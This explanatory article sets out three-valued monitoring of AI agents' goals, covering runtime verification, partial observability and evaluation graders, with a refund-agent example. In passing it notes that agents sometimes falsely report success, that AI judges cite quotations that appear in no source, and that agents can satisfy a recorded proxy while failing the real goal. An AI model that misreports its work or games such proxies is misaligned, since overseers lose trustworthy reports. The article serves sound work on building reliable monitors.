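# Satisfied, uncertain or violated: three-valued goal monitoring for AI systems

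## Why pass and fail are not enough

Three-valued goal monitoring is a method for checking whether an AI system did what its operators wanted. It labels each goal satisfied, violated, or, when the evidence does not settle which, uncertain. Several fields use similar labels. Engineers who test telecom equipment have an "inconclusive" verdict, computer scientists who monitor running programs use a question mark, and researchers who evaluate AI agents published at least six label sets of this kind in 2026 alone.

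An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools, to carry out a task. A goal is a condition that the agent's run should bring about, keep true or avoid. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in the run. A monitor is a program, model or person that reads evidence about the run and assigns a status to a goal. The term "monitor" comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks executions as they happen instead of exploring a full model of the system in advance. In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor's result is "true" if an observer knows that the property holds, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise.

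People often confuse whether an agent met its goal with what the evidence shows about it. If the goal is clearly worded and its deadline has passed, the agent either met it or did not. But a status describes only the evidence, which allows three possibilities. Satisfied means the evidence establishes that the agent met the goal, violated means it establishes that the agent did not, and uncertain means it establishes neither.

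Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, separates the transcript (another word for the trace) from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor that reads only the closing message can't confirm that the reservation exists, because agents sometimes report success falsely.

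### A refund on its first day

The same guide sketches an evaluation for a support agent that must handle a refund, and a slightly richer refund makes a good standing example. A customer writes to an online shop about a damaged item and asks for her money back. An agent takes the request, and she leaves the chat before it finishes. The root goal is that all five of these hold:

- A: the agent checked the customer's identity before it changed anything in her account.
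- B: the shop's database records the correct refund.
- C: the customer heard about the refund, by email (C1) or by phone (C2).
- D: every statement that the agent made to the customer was true.
- E: the money reaches the customer's bank within five days.

The root is an AND, so it needs every one of the five. C is an OR, so either channel will do.

On the evening of the first day, the monitor has a complete log of tool calls for A, and the identity check comes before the first account change. For B it has the database row, and the amount matches the order. The email bounced, which settles C1. For C2, the agent asked the shop's phone desk to call the customer, but the monitor has no access to the phone desk's records. For D it has the full text of the chat. An AI judge, meaning a language model asked to decide whether another system's run met a goal, has read the chat but cannot reach a verdict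 on the agent's statement that her loyalty points would stay as they were, because the shop's policy supports either reading. For E, the payment provider has accepted the transfer, but the customer's bank has reported nothing, and most of the five days remain.

### Two ways to be wrong

Now suppose that the monitor's form has only two boxes. The doubtful goals have to go somewhere.

One option is to pass every goal by default unless the evidence shows that it failed. E then passes on the first evening, before any money has arrived, and C2 passes too, because nobody looked. A failure that nobody looked for is therefore recorded the same way as a success. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from tests of phones and payment terminals. The test required a QR code to be visible in the final screenshot, but the check confirmed only that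 a screenshot had been taken. The record was marked PASS, although it was also flagged for human review, and the screenshot showed a menu and no QR code. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes the same mistake in business agents, where an agent diagnoses "no outage" when telemetry is unreachable.

The other option is fail by default, where a goal fails unless the evidence shows success. This is more cautious, and some people choose it deliberately. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do structural engineering, scores a required result as unsuccessful if it can't be recovered because the run, trace or parsing step is incomplete. Losing records therefore can't improve a run's score, but the score mixes the agent's mistakes with failures it didn't cause.

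Sometimes the grader is at fault. In one evaluation that *EIO-Agents* (2026) reports, a jury of models assessed a healthcare operations agent, and 77 of the jury's decisions rested on invalid evidence. In 70 of these, the juror cited only a quotation that appears in no source, and in the other 7, only the user's message. *EIO-Agents* classifies these as evaluator faults and excludes them from scoring. A fail-by-default rule would count all 77 against the agent.

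In a more serious example from Anthropic, the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. The new setup accounts for an unknown part of that gain, but a grader that marks an answer wrong whenever it cannot match it to the expected one can clearly make a score much too low.

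The choice of default can greatly change the pass rate. Liu and colleagues also ran a field study with 80 claims about what happened in their device tests. Human reviewers labelled 27 claims as pass, 2 as fail, 44 as having a blocked device and 7 as having uncertain evidence. Passing the last two groups by default gives a pass rate of 97.5% (78 of 80), while failing them by default gives 34% (27 of 80), with no change in what any device did. This is an extreme case, since few studies will have so many blocked devices and a strict reader could call some of the blocked claims failures outright.

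Adding a third status can also go wrong, because a monitor that always returns "uncertain" never makes a mistake but is useless. Liu and colleagues make this point about verifiers that never return PASS, so they count the true passes a verifier recognises as well as the false ones it lets through.

### Four reasons for uncertainty

"Uncertain" alone is of little help to the person who has to act on it. She may need to wait, fetch a record, ask a colleague or write a test, depending on why the status is uncertain, so the monitor should also record which of four reasons applies.

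A goal is pending when later events can still decide it. E is pending on the first evening. The same situation occurs in the payment tests of Liu and colleagues, where four payment calls all returned as technically successful, but only two of the orders were paid. The other two were still waiting for the buyer, with a paid amount of 0.00. A waiting order is not a success, and it can't be counted as a failure until a deadline has passed and someone has watched for long enough.

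Unobserved means that the deciding facts are not in the monitor's evidence. C2 is unobserved. Whether the phone desk called her is already settled, so waiting will not help; somebody has to get the call records. A judge without the facts may produce a verdict anyway. In one of the device tests, the screenshot of the phone failed, and the testing system still judged the claim about the phone, using a picture of the payment terminal. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that in such cases a judge confined to the text in front of it relies on its prior beliefs and may mark down valid but unfamiliar kinds of work. It proposes a judge that can check the facts by rereading files, querying the system's state or repeating a critical step.

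Undecided means that a judge or classifier has the evidence but is not confident enough either way. D is undecided because of the sentence about loyalty points. A judge can report this only if its instructions allow it, and Anthropic advises engineers to let a model judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Statistical tests can be undecided in a similar way. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether an agent's success rate over many runs clears a threshold. With 45 successes in 50 runs and a threshold of 85%, the success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches down to about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the rate is the same but the interval is narrower, and the agent passes.

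Unchecked means that no check of the goal ran. If the shop had never set up a judge for D, then D would be unchecked, even with a complete chat log. The QR code is also unchecked, because the check that ran tested something else. Security software has recorded this reason separately for years. Broadcom's documentation page *Results Reported by the Scanner* lists "not checked" for a rule that contains no check, "unknown" for a rule whose evidence the scanner cannot find, and "error" for a check that broke down. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the format behind such scans in its *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, which requires a result record for every selected rule. This rules out the easiest way to hide an unchecked goal, which is to omit it from the results.

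A goal can remain uncertain while the reason for the uncertainty changes. E is pending until the five days are over. After that, if the shop cannot see the customer's bank account, E is still uncertain because it is unobserved, and the useful response changes from waiting to asking her.

"Uncertain" can also be overused as a label for any awkward case. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on designing checks for the software around agents, allows a check to report incapacity only if somebody called it incorrectly or if one of a fixed set of reference files is missing or unreadable. An empty file from the agent does not qualify. If the task was to write a summary and the file is blank, the monitor has enough evidence to report a violation.

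### When the goal does not apply

Suppose the customer had only asked how returns work, and the agent had answered without changing her account. What is the status of A, which requires an identity check before any account change?

A should be recorded as not applicable, a separate result from uncertain, because the agent made no account change and the precondition never arose. A is true in the strict logical sense, since no account change happened without an identity check before it. But counting that as a pass would give a perfect record on identity checks to an agent that never touches an account. Calling A uncertain would be worse, because the log is complete and nothing about the run is in doubt.

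Some real systems give the same verdict when a rule does not apply and when no one can tell whether it was met. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a model that checks an agent's output against up to a thousand written rules at once and returns YES, NO or N/A for each. If a rule requires a response to cite the regulation it applies, the model returns N/A both when the response applies no regulation and when it cites one but leaves unclear which one it applies. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can call for different reactions. An operator can ignore a rule that does not apply, but may need to escalate an undetermined one to someone who can settle it.

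They suggest checking the precondition as a separate criterion. For the refund agent, the monitor first checks whether the agent changed the account. If it did not, A is not applicable. If it did, the monitor looks for the identity check. If the log is too incomplete to show whether the account was changed, A is uncertain because it may not apply. Liu and colleagues hold that neither unknown applicability nor an empty list of requirements can ever justify a PASS.

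### The same statuses under other names

The three statuses have many names across these fields. ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, a glossary from the European telecom standards body, has one of the plainest versions, in which a test verdict is "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Most of the other labels translate easily, though some meaning is lost.

| Source | Satisfied | Violated | Uncertain | Caution |
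|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollig | true | false | ? | Covers unfinished runs and partial observation alike |
| ETSI | pass | fail | inconclusive | One label for every reason |
| Broadcom | pass | fail | unknown, not checked, error | "Error" concerns the check, not the computer |
| Song | Pass | Fail | Indeterminate | Counts as a failure for safety rules |
| *Bounded Loops* | PASS | REJECT | INCAPACITY | Allowed in two situations only |
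| *StructureClaw* | pass | fail | unavailable | "Inapplicable" is separate |
| Pitis and colleagues | YES | NO | part of N/A | N/A also means not applicable |
| *AgentAssay* | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive | Concerns a rate over many runs |

### Why agents produce so much uncertainty

B was the easy goal to check because a short program can compare the fields in a refund record with the order. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) find that such checks work best on structured state, such as database fields, test results, code changes and transaction receipts. They contrast this with requests like "make this document accurate", which generally can't be reduced to one test.

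To monitor that request, someone has to split the document into claims and find a source for each. The status of some claims may be uncertain because their sources are behind a paywall, others because they concern next year, and others because they are judgements on which two experts would differ. Zhu and Cai recommend layers of checking: automatic checks for whatever a machine can verify, tests from the field in question, independent models where they help, and a person responsible for the rest. They advise against using the acting model as the only judge of its own work, since it will tend to make the same errors as a judge that it makes as an agent.

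Pitis and colleagues find the same limit in how rules are written. A human auditor can tell from the trace alone whether a response cites the regulation it applies, but not whether it complies with all relevant securities regulations. Pitis and colleagues want the second kind of rule broken into specific questions before a monitor checks it. This helps, but it turns one vague goal into dozens of small ones, and someone then has to write rules for combining their statuses.

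Zhu and Cai call outcome verification "the missing middle" of agent systems. The evaluations they examined tend to measure whether the model chose a plausible action, or whether the final state matched a benchmark's test. But delegation is safe only if the agent interprets the request correctly, the person who made it has the authority to make it, each action is permissible when the agent takes it, the environment responds as the agent assumed, and someone observes the final state and its side effects. Under Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, a task's status can be "completed" without any assurance that the outcome is what the person who delegated the task wanted.

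They claim more broadly that agents' means of acting have grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify the results. They call their work a critical review of representative systems, and it does not measure the whole field, but the refund agent fits the pattern. A and B, the two goals that a program can settle on the first evening, both concern the shop's own records. C2 and E depend on a phone desk and a bank, and each new tool that lets an agent act through other people's systems will tend to add more goals like these.

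## Status while a run is still going

On the first evening of the refund run, goal E is still pending. The monitor has only the first part of the trace and must work out which goals that part already settles. Runtime verification has an exact method for this, which needs a language for goals about time and a rule for applying that language to an unfinished trace.

### A language for goals about time

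The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, simple facts such as "the database holds a refund" are true or false, and operators connect the steps:

- "Always p", written G p, means that p is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually p", written F p, means that p is true now or at some later step.
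- "Next p", written X p, means that p is true at the step that follows.

Operators can be nested. G(request → F grant) means that whenever a customer requests a refund, the shop eventually grants it.

Researchers who program software agents draw a similar distinction. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, separate achievement goals, which an agent drops once it has reached the desired state, from maintenance goals, which it must keep true indefinitely. For their Mars rover, performing an experiment is an achievement goal, and keeping enough charge to return to base is a maintenance goal. Achievement goals correspond roughly to "eventually" and maintenance goals to "always".

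LTL describes traces that never end, on which every formula is either true or false. A monitor has only the finite beginning of a trace, called a prefix, so it needs another rule for assigning a formula's status.

### Three values for an unfinished trace

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base their rule on all the ways in which the trace could continue. Let u be the prefix so far, φ the goal, and uw the endless trace that results when the continuation w follows u. The status of φ after u is:

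- true, if uw satisfies φ for every w;
- false, if uw satisfies φ for no w;
- inconclusive, written "?", if uw satisfies φ for some w but not for others.

While a run is still going, a goal can be satisfied, violated or uncertain, and the usual reason for uncertainty is that the goal is "pending". A prefix of the run that guarantees success is called a "good prefix", and one that rules out success is called a "bad prefix". Bauer and colleagues take these terms from earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi.

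The rule covers every logically possible continuation of the run, however unlikely. E is therefore inconclusive on the first evening even if the payment provider has never lost a transfer.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008), a later comparison of such rules, states two requirements that explain the design. Impartiality means that a monitor never reports true or false while some continuation of the run could still prove it wrong, which is impossible if those are its only two values. Anticipation means that it reports true or false as soon as every continuation would lead to the same verdict.

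### Four goals on a short trace

This shortened version of the refund run has four steps. The table gives the status of four goals of different shapes after each step.

| Step | The database eventually holds a refund | No account change before the identity check | The shop never refunds more than the price | The shop eventually grants every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer requests a refund | ? | ? | ? | ? |
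| 2. The agent checks her identity | ? | true | ? | ? |
| 3. The agent changes her account | ? | true | ? | ? |
| 4. The shop grants the refund and records the correct amount | true | true | ? | ? |

"The database eventually holds a refund" becomes true at step 4. Before that, no prefix can make it false, however long the customer has waited, because the refund could always appear at the next step.

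The goal "the shop never refunds more than the price" works the opposite way. One excessive payment would make it false, but four correct steps don't make it true, because the fifth could break it. Computer scientists call goals like this safety properties, and they call goals like the eventual refund co-safety or guarantee properties. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that every safety property that can fail is refuted by some finite prefix, and every guarantee property that can succeed is confirmed by one.

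A prefix can settle goal A, "no account change before the identity check", as true or false. LTL expresses this goal with another operator, "until", as "no change until the check". If the agent had changed the account first, A would have become false at that moment. Since the check came first, A is true from step 2 onward, whatever the agent does later. A stays open only while a run contains neither a check nor a change.

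A stricter shop might demand a fresh check before every change. That goal begins with "always", so one unchecked change refutes it and no partial run can confirm it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a related rule on an agent that responds to computer incidents and runs on a small Llama model. The monitor blocked a destructive repair when approval was missing or stale. It got the approval's validity from ordinary application code, not from the model. The demonstration had only four runs, and the paper does not treat them as a statistical study.

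Goals about order also depend on the log recording the order correctly, which it may not do when an agent makes several tool calls in parallel. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) extends the three-valued rule to such runs. A designer first declares which actions are independent of one another, and the monitor then gives the same status whatever order the log lists them in. For A, the designer should declare the check and the change dependent, because A is about their order.

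The goal "the shop eventually grants every request" stays inconclusive forever. Even after step 4, a new request could arrive and go unanswered, and however many requests are waiting, the shop could still grant them all. No finite trace is therefore a good or a bad prefix for this goal, even though the goal is reasonable.

### What a deadline changes

E has a deadline, and this makes it much easier to monitor than "the money eventually arrives". Suppose that the monitor takes one step a day. E then means that the money arrives today, or at the next step, or at the one after that, up to the fifth. In LTL this is a nest of "next" operators:

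arrived ∨ X(arrived ∨ X(arrived ∨ …))

If the money arrives on day three, E becomes true on day three. If day five ends without the money arriving, and the monitor would have seen it arrive, E becomes false because no continuation can make it true. Gorostiaga and Sánchez note in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* that in any logic that guarantees an answer within a finite number of steps, every success and every failure shows up in some finite prefix.

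A missed deadline often means that an event did not happen. A monitor that runs only when a new log entry arrives might not run at the end of day five, so it needs a clock as well as a log. Bauer and colleagues also define a timed version of their logic, in which events carry real times and the monitor need not count in whole days.

Suppose the goal "the shop eventually grants every request" is given a deadline of five days per request. The goal becomes false once any request waits longer than that, but it still can't become true while new requests may arrive. If the goal also covers only requests made in March, the monitor can determine whether it is true or false by 5 April at the latest.

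The end of the run can also settle a goal. There are then no continuations to consider, so a two-valued rule for finite traces is enough. Under this rule, an "eventually" goal that has not come true is false, and an "always" goal that nothing has broken is true. The goal "the shop eventually grants every request" is true if no request is still open.

When the run ends, the result for A can depend on which form of "until" the designer used. The standard form requires the check to happen at some point, but a weaker form drops that requirement. If a customer only asks how returns work, and the agent neither checks her identity nor changes her account, A is false under the standard form and true under the weaker one. The better record here is "not applicable", since the agent changed nothing. While the run continues, the two forms have the same three-valued status at every step, so a designer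 who tests only on unfinished runs won't notice which one she has written.

The status also depends on when the monitor closes the trace. The refund agent stops on the first evening. If the monitor closes the trace then, it will report E as violated a few hours after the transfer left. The monitor has to keep the trace open until the last deadline has passed, even though the agent has long since moved on to other customers.

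A monitor can sometimes determine a goal's status before the deadline by using assumptions about the system. Suppose the provider cancels the transfer on day four. Under the plain rule, E is still inconclusive, because it is logically possible that the money arrives on day five. If the designer adds the assumption that a new transfer takes at least two days, no permitted continuation satisfies the goal, and the monitor can report a violation at once. Gorostiaga and Sánchez cite earlier work in which such assumptions make otherwise unmonitorable goals monitorable. However, the reported status can be wrong if the assumption is false, for example because a bank has introduced same-day transfers.

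This kind of logic can express some time limits but not others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a property that a monitor can check on a system containing a language model. To check a cap on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, the monitor has to do arithmetic as well as track the order of events. The survey recommends richer languages for such goals.

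A drawback of deadlines is that they change the goal. If the money arrives on day six, E is violated even though the customer has her refund. That verdict is right if the shop promised five days, but misleading if an engineer chose the deadline only to make the goal easier to check.

### How the monitor is built

A monitor cannot go through infinitely many continuations one by one. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by doing the work in advance and storing the result in a small machine:

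1. Write down the formula φ and its negation.
2. Turn each into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts exactly those endless traces which satisfy the formula.
3. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any endless trace that starts there. This is the emptiness check. A state that fails it is a dead end.
4. Treat every state that passes as an accepting state for finite traces. The automaton for φ now accepts the prefixes from which φ can still succeed, and the automaton for its negation accepts those from which φ can still fail.
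5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix leads to exactly one state, and run them side by side as a single machine.
6. Label each combined state. If φ can still both succeed and fail, the output is "?". If it can no longer fail, the output is true, and if it can no longer succeed, the output is false. Then merge the states that behave alike.

For goal A, the resulting machine has three states. It starts in a waiting state with the output "?" and stays there until an identity check or an account change happens. An identity check moves it to the "true" state, and an account change without a check moves it to the "false" state. Bauer and colleagues get the same machine for a computer program that must not start parallel threads before it has finished initialising.

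After each event, the monitor only has to follow one arrow and read the label. In the worst case, the size of the machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems to be rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of specifications from real projects. For the 54 that a monitor could ever settle, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

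### Why a settled status does not change

Once a monitor of this kind reports true or false, no later event can change the verdict. It reports true only when every possible continuation of the run satisfies the goal, and false only when every continuation violates it. In the monitor's state machine, the states that give these verdicts have transitions only back to themselves, so the monitor can stop reading events for that goal.

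This makes conclusive statuses safe to rely on, but it also makes the wording of the goal important. Suppose the shop's database holds the refund on the first evening and a clerk deletes it by mistake a week later. "The database eventually holds a refund" is still true, because the database did hold one. The shop probably wanted the refund to appear and then stay, which in LTL is "eventually always", F G refund. No prefix can settle that formula, because a refund that is there now could be deleted later, and a deleted one could be restored permanently. In practice, the shop can instead check on a fixed date, for example whether the refund is in the database when the accounts close at the end of the month.

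### Goals that no prefix can settle

After step 1 of the short trace, A is inconclusive, but a single further event could settle it. "The shop eventually grants every request" is also inconclusive, but no number of further events will settle it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and call a goal monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the equivalent condition that every finite trace must have some finite extension that settles the goal.

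Earlier definitions of monitorability were narrower, and one included only safety properties, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). Bauer and colleagues show that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some goals that are neither.

Many goals that engineers write down still fail the test. Of the 97 formulas in the collection, 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "?" (another passage of the same paper gives 44). Those formulas came from the design of concurrent systems, where engineers can analyse a whole model in advance and have no reason to avoid "eventually". The share among agents' goals may be quite different, but "the agent eventually answers every message" is easy to write and has the same defect.

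One objection is that monitoring is useless for a goal that may become undecidable during a run. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Towards partial monitoring*, explain that most definitions of monitorability are strict because a monitor that has read an ugly prefix will report "?" for ever and might as well be switched off. On this view, engineers should monitor only goals that are certain to remain decidable.

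Bauer and colleagues reply in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that such goals are too common in practice to exclude, and that the monitor should report more than "?". Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, splits the inconclusive status into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If the three-valued rule gives a conclusive status, the monitor keeps it. Otherwise, it reports the status the goal would have if the run ended now, prefixed with "presumably". On the short trace, "the shop eventually grants every request" is presumably false from step 1, while the customer's request is open, and presumably true from step 4. If another customer asks for a refund, it becomes presumably false again.

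That is useful to a manager who wants to know whether any requests are waiting. It also guards against a mistake that two-valued tools make. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a four-valued monitor with MonPoly, an independent two-valued one, on 18 traces from a medical evacuation scenario. The four-valued monitor reported a violation at six points in time, and MonPoly flagged five of these and no others. But in one case MonPoly reported a definite violation where the four-valued status was only "presumably false".

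But the word "presumably" is misleading, because the extra values aren't forecasts. E is presumably false as soon as the transfer leaves, since the money would not have arrived if the run stopped there. A healthy one-hour-old transfer has the same status as one that has been stuck for four days. A dashboard that showed "presumably false" in red would raise an alarm over every refund the shop makes. "Open" and "nothing outstanding" would be more accurate labels.

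Adding truth values does not make every goal monitorable. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) studies a logic with more truth values and finds that some formulas become monitorable under it while others stop being monitorable. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is guaranteed to become correct eventually, but the operator does not know when she can start relying on it.

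Ferrando and Cardoso answer the objection differently. They accept that after some prefixes the monitor can never reach a true or false verdict, and they add a fourth output, "give up", for those cases. To build this partial monitor, they take the standard machine and examine each state labelled "?". If no path leads from that state to a true or false state, they change its label to "give up". Otherwise the label stays the same.

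This helps most with goals that are decidable on some runs and not on others. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a goal weakly monitorable if at least one prefix is not ugly, and gives an example of the form "p now, and p infinitely often". Suppose p is a signal that a service sends to show it is working. If the signal is missing at the first step, the goal is immediately false. If it is present, nothing later can settle the goal. A strict definition would exclude this goal, but a partial monitor can still catch the early failure, though it gives no verdict on other runs.

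Partial monitors can also ignore individual events that no longer matter. After the customer requests a refund, A depends on both identity checks and account changes. Once an identity check has come before any account change, neither kind of event can affect the result, so the shop can stop sending them to the monitor. Ferrando and Cardoso had robots in mind, which may have little computing power and memory.

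A partial monitor can only give up on a goal that is undecidable from the start. In one of Ferrando and Cardoso's examples, a rover in a nuclear facility must always eventually inspect a certain tank, and the monitor gives up before the rover has moved. They concede that in simple cases like this it is better to rewrite the goal so that a monitor can decide it.

"Give up" also needs care when the monitor records why a goal is uncertain. "Pending" implies that the reader should wait, which is sensible if the run will end and settle the matter. For a service that runs indefinitely, waiting achieves nothing, but whoever wrote the goal can help by revising it. For example, they could replace "the agent eventually answers every message" with "the agent answers every message within a day", and the monitor would then report a violation the first time a message went unanswered for more than a day.

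## Status when the monitor sees only part of what happened

Five days after the refund run began, its last deadline has passed, but C2 is still uncertain because the monitor has no access to the phone desk's call records. During a run, a monitor has to allow for every way the trace could continue. When part of the trace is hidden, it also has to allow for everything that could have happened there.

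### Two runs that look the same

If two runs leave the same evidence, but the goal holds in one and fails in the other, no monitor that uses only this evidence can be right about both. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applies this result, which draws on earlier work on information in multi-agent systems, to language-model agents.

A monitor determines the status from its evidence alone, so it gives the same status to any two runs that produce the same evidence. Suppose the goal held in one of these runs and failed in the other. "Satisfied" would be wrong for the run in which the goal failed, and "violated" would be wrong for the run in which it held, so the monitor can avoid a mistake only by reporting "uncertain".

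Conversely, if runs that leave the same evidence always either all meet the goal or all fail it, then a perfect monitor exists, because it can assign each body of evidence the answer that is correct for all those runs. Let q(z) be the evidence that run z leaves, and let f(z) be true if z meets the goal and false otherwise. A monitor h with h(q(z)) = f(z) for every run z exists exactly when q(z) = q(z′) always implies f(z) = f(z′). Huang notes that this shows only that such a monitor exists, and gives no way to compute its answers.

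The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a stronger model or a human expert given the same evidence has the same problem.

In Huang's example, a phone company's customer service agent must not restore a line whose contract has ended. In two runs, the customer's record shows a current contract and the agent restores the line. The record is correct in the first run, but in the second, the contract ended yesterday and nobody has updated the record. The logs are identical, though the agent broke the rule only in the second run.

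A monitor with the full log can therefore determine whether the agent restored a line after a record showed the contract as ended, but it can't generally determine whether the contract had actually ended. Neither can the agent, nor a gate, which is software that can refuse an agent's calls before they run. Huang's result applies to all three if, for each, two possible runs look the same but differ in the true state of the contract. Determining whether the contract had ended would require the environment to record its complete true state, which published collections of agent runs don't include.

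An engineer can make the goal checkable by rewriting it in terms of the record. This is often sensible, and B in the refund run already concerns what the shop's database records. But an agent may satisfy the rewritten goal and still fail at what the company cares about. If contract records are usually a day late, an agent can score perfectly on recorded contracts and still restore expired lines every day.

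Two monitors can also give the same goal different statuses without either being wrong, because a status always depends on the evidence available. The shop's monitor can't settle C2, but a supervisor at the phone desk can by reading the call records. In a benchmark, the assessor may have notes about planted faults that the agent never saw. It therefore helps to record which evidence the monitor had.

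### What an observer can know

Bollig builds this limit into the definition of a status. The monitor considers all the runs that the system could produce and that fit the observations so far. Its status for a goal is then:

- true, if the goal holds in every one of those runs;
- false, if the goal fails in every one of them;
- "?", if it holds in some and fails in others.

In this framework, an observer "knows" something when it is true in every run the observer can't rule out. If the monitor sees every event and any continuation is possible, this definition gives the same status as the three-valued rule for unfinished traces.

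The table shows C2 on a trace of four events, one of them hidden. We assume that the desk makes one call per request and none after it closes the ticket. The last two columns give the status of C2 under two working practices at the desk.

| Event | What the monitor sees | If the desk closes every ticket after its call | If the desk closes a ticket only after reaching the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
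| 1. The email to the customer bounces | The bounce | ? | ? |
| 2. The agent asks the desk to call her | The request | ? | ? |
| 3. She answers the desk's call | Nothing | ? | ? |
| 4. The desk closes the ticket | The closure | ? | true |

If the desk closes every ticket, two runs fit what the monitor has seen by the end. The customer answered in one and the phone rang out in the other, so the status stays at "?", but the reason changes. C2 was pending before event 4, because the desk might still have called, and is unobserved afterwards.

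If the desk closes a ticket only after reaching the customer, the system can't produce a run in which the call goes unanswered and the ticket closes. The only remaining run is the one in which she answered, so C2 is true. The monitor saw the same three events under both practices, but it could draw a conclusion from the last event only because it had information about how the desk works.

Bollig explores similar differences with four small invented systems. In each, an error can occur that the observer can't see directly. In the first, a visible signal appears two steps after any error, so the observer soon finds out. In the second, runs with and without an error look the same to the observer forever. The third sends a signal at every step except when the error occurs, so the observer can detect the error from the missing signal. In the fourth, a signal always follows an error eventually,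 but the delay has no limit, so the observer can't conclude from its absence that no error has occurred.

A designer can check in advance which of these situations applies. Bollig writes the requirement "whenever the error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it occurred" as a logical formula. A model checker, a program that examines all possible executions of a model, can then test the system's design against the formula. For the refund agent, such a check could have shown before the first customer arrived that the monitor could never settle C2. The shop could then have asked the desk to change its practice or share its records.

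Designers sometimes want the observer to remain uncertain. Opacity, also discussed in the same notes, requires that an observer never learn that a secret event has occurred. A clinic, for example, might keep its phone calls out of an agent's logs. The monitor then can't confirm that a patient heard her results by phone unless the clinic gives up some confidentiality.

### Facts established and facts not ruled out

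Checking every compatible run is often impractical. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) describes a simpler method that tracks two sets of facts. The method is for robots that run on ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. An engineer's model lists the nodes and connections the robot should have, and a monitor compares it with the running system.

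The model supplies a set of required facts and a larger set of permitted facts, which includes all the required ones. The monitor keeps one set of facts that it has established and another of facts that it can't rule out. The second set always contains the first. The verdict is then:

- PASS, if the monitor has established every required fact and every fact that it can't rule out is permitted;
- FAIL, if it has ruled out a required fact or established a fact that is not permitted;
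- UNKNOWN, otherwise.

Both sets also include whatever follows from their members by fixed rules. For example, a sender and a receiver that use the same channel and message type form a possible link.

These verdicts are sound as long as the monitor's evidence is accurate, so that it never establishes a false fact or rules out a true one. The true facts then include everything the monitor has established and nothing it has ruled out. If it has established every required fact, the system has all of them. If every fact it can't rule out is permitted, the system can't contain a forbidden one.

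Suppose a robot's model requires 11 nodes, as in the case study by Damera and Baras, and permits no others. One of the required nodes is the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. One further program, a debugging tool, might also be running. The table shows five situations the monitor could be in.

| Situation | Nodes established | Nodes not ruled out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 required nodes respond, and a complete inventory shows nothing else | 11 | 11 | PASS |
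| 10 respond, and the lidar's response is missing | 10 | 11 | UNKNOWN |
| 10 respond, and a complete inventory shows no lidar | 10 | 10 | FAIL |
| 10 respond, the lidar's response is missing, and the debugging tool responds | 11 | 12 | FAIL |
| All 11 respond, but the inventory could have missed the debugging tool | 11 | 12 | UNKNOWN |

In the second situation, the monitor has ruled out the debugging tool but not the lidar. The last two situations have the same counts but different verdicts because the method compares the facts themselves, not just how many there are.

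The lidar's missing response does not prove that the lidar is absent, because the sensor may have been busy or still starting up, or its response may have been lost. The monitor should report the lidar as absent only if there are grounds to believe that the monitor's inventory was complete and covered the right version of the system. One reliable sighting of an unexpected node, however, is enough for a FAIL.

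Because of this caution, a node that is actually missing can stay UNKNOWN forever. Damera and Baras can guarantee a time limit only by also assuming that the monitor gets a complete and exact picture once the system has stayed unchanged for some time δ. If the monitor also takes samples at most h apart and reports each result within η, it will report a lasting fault within δ + h + η. Their monitor checks the system every five seconds, so if the picture took two seconds to become exact and a report took one, the limit would be about eight seconds plus query time.

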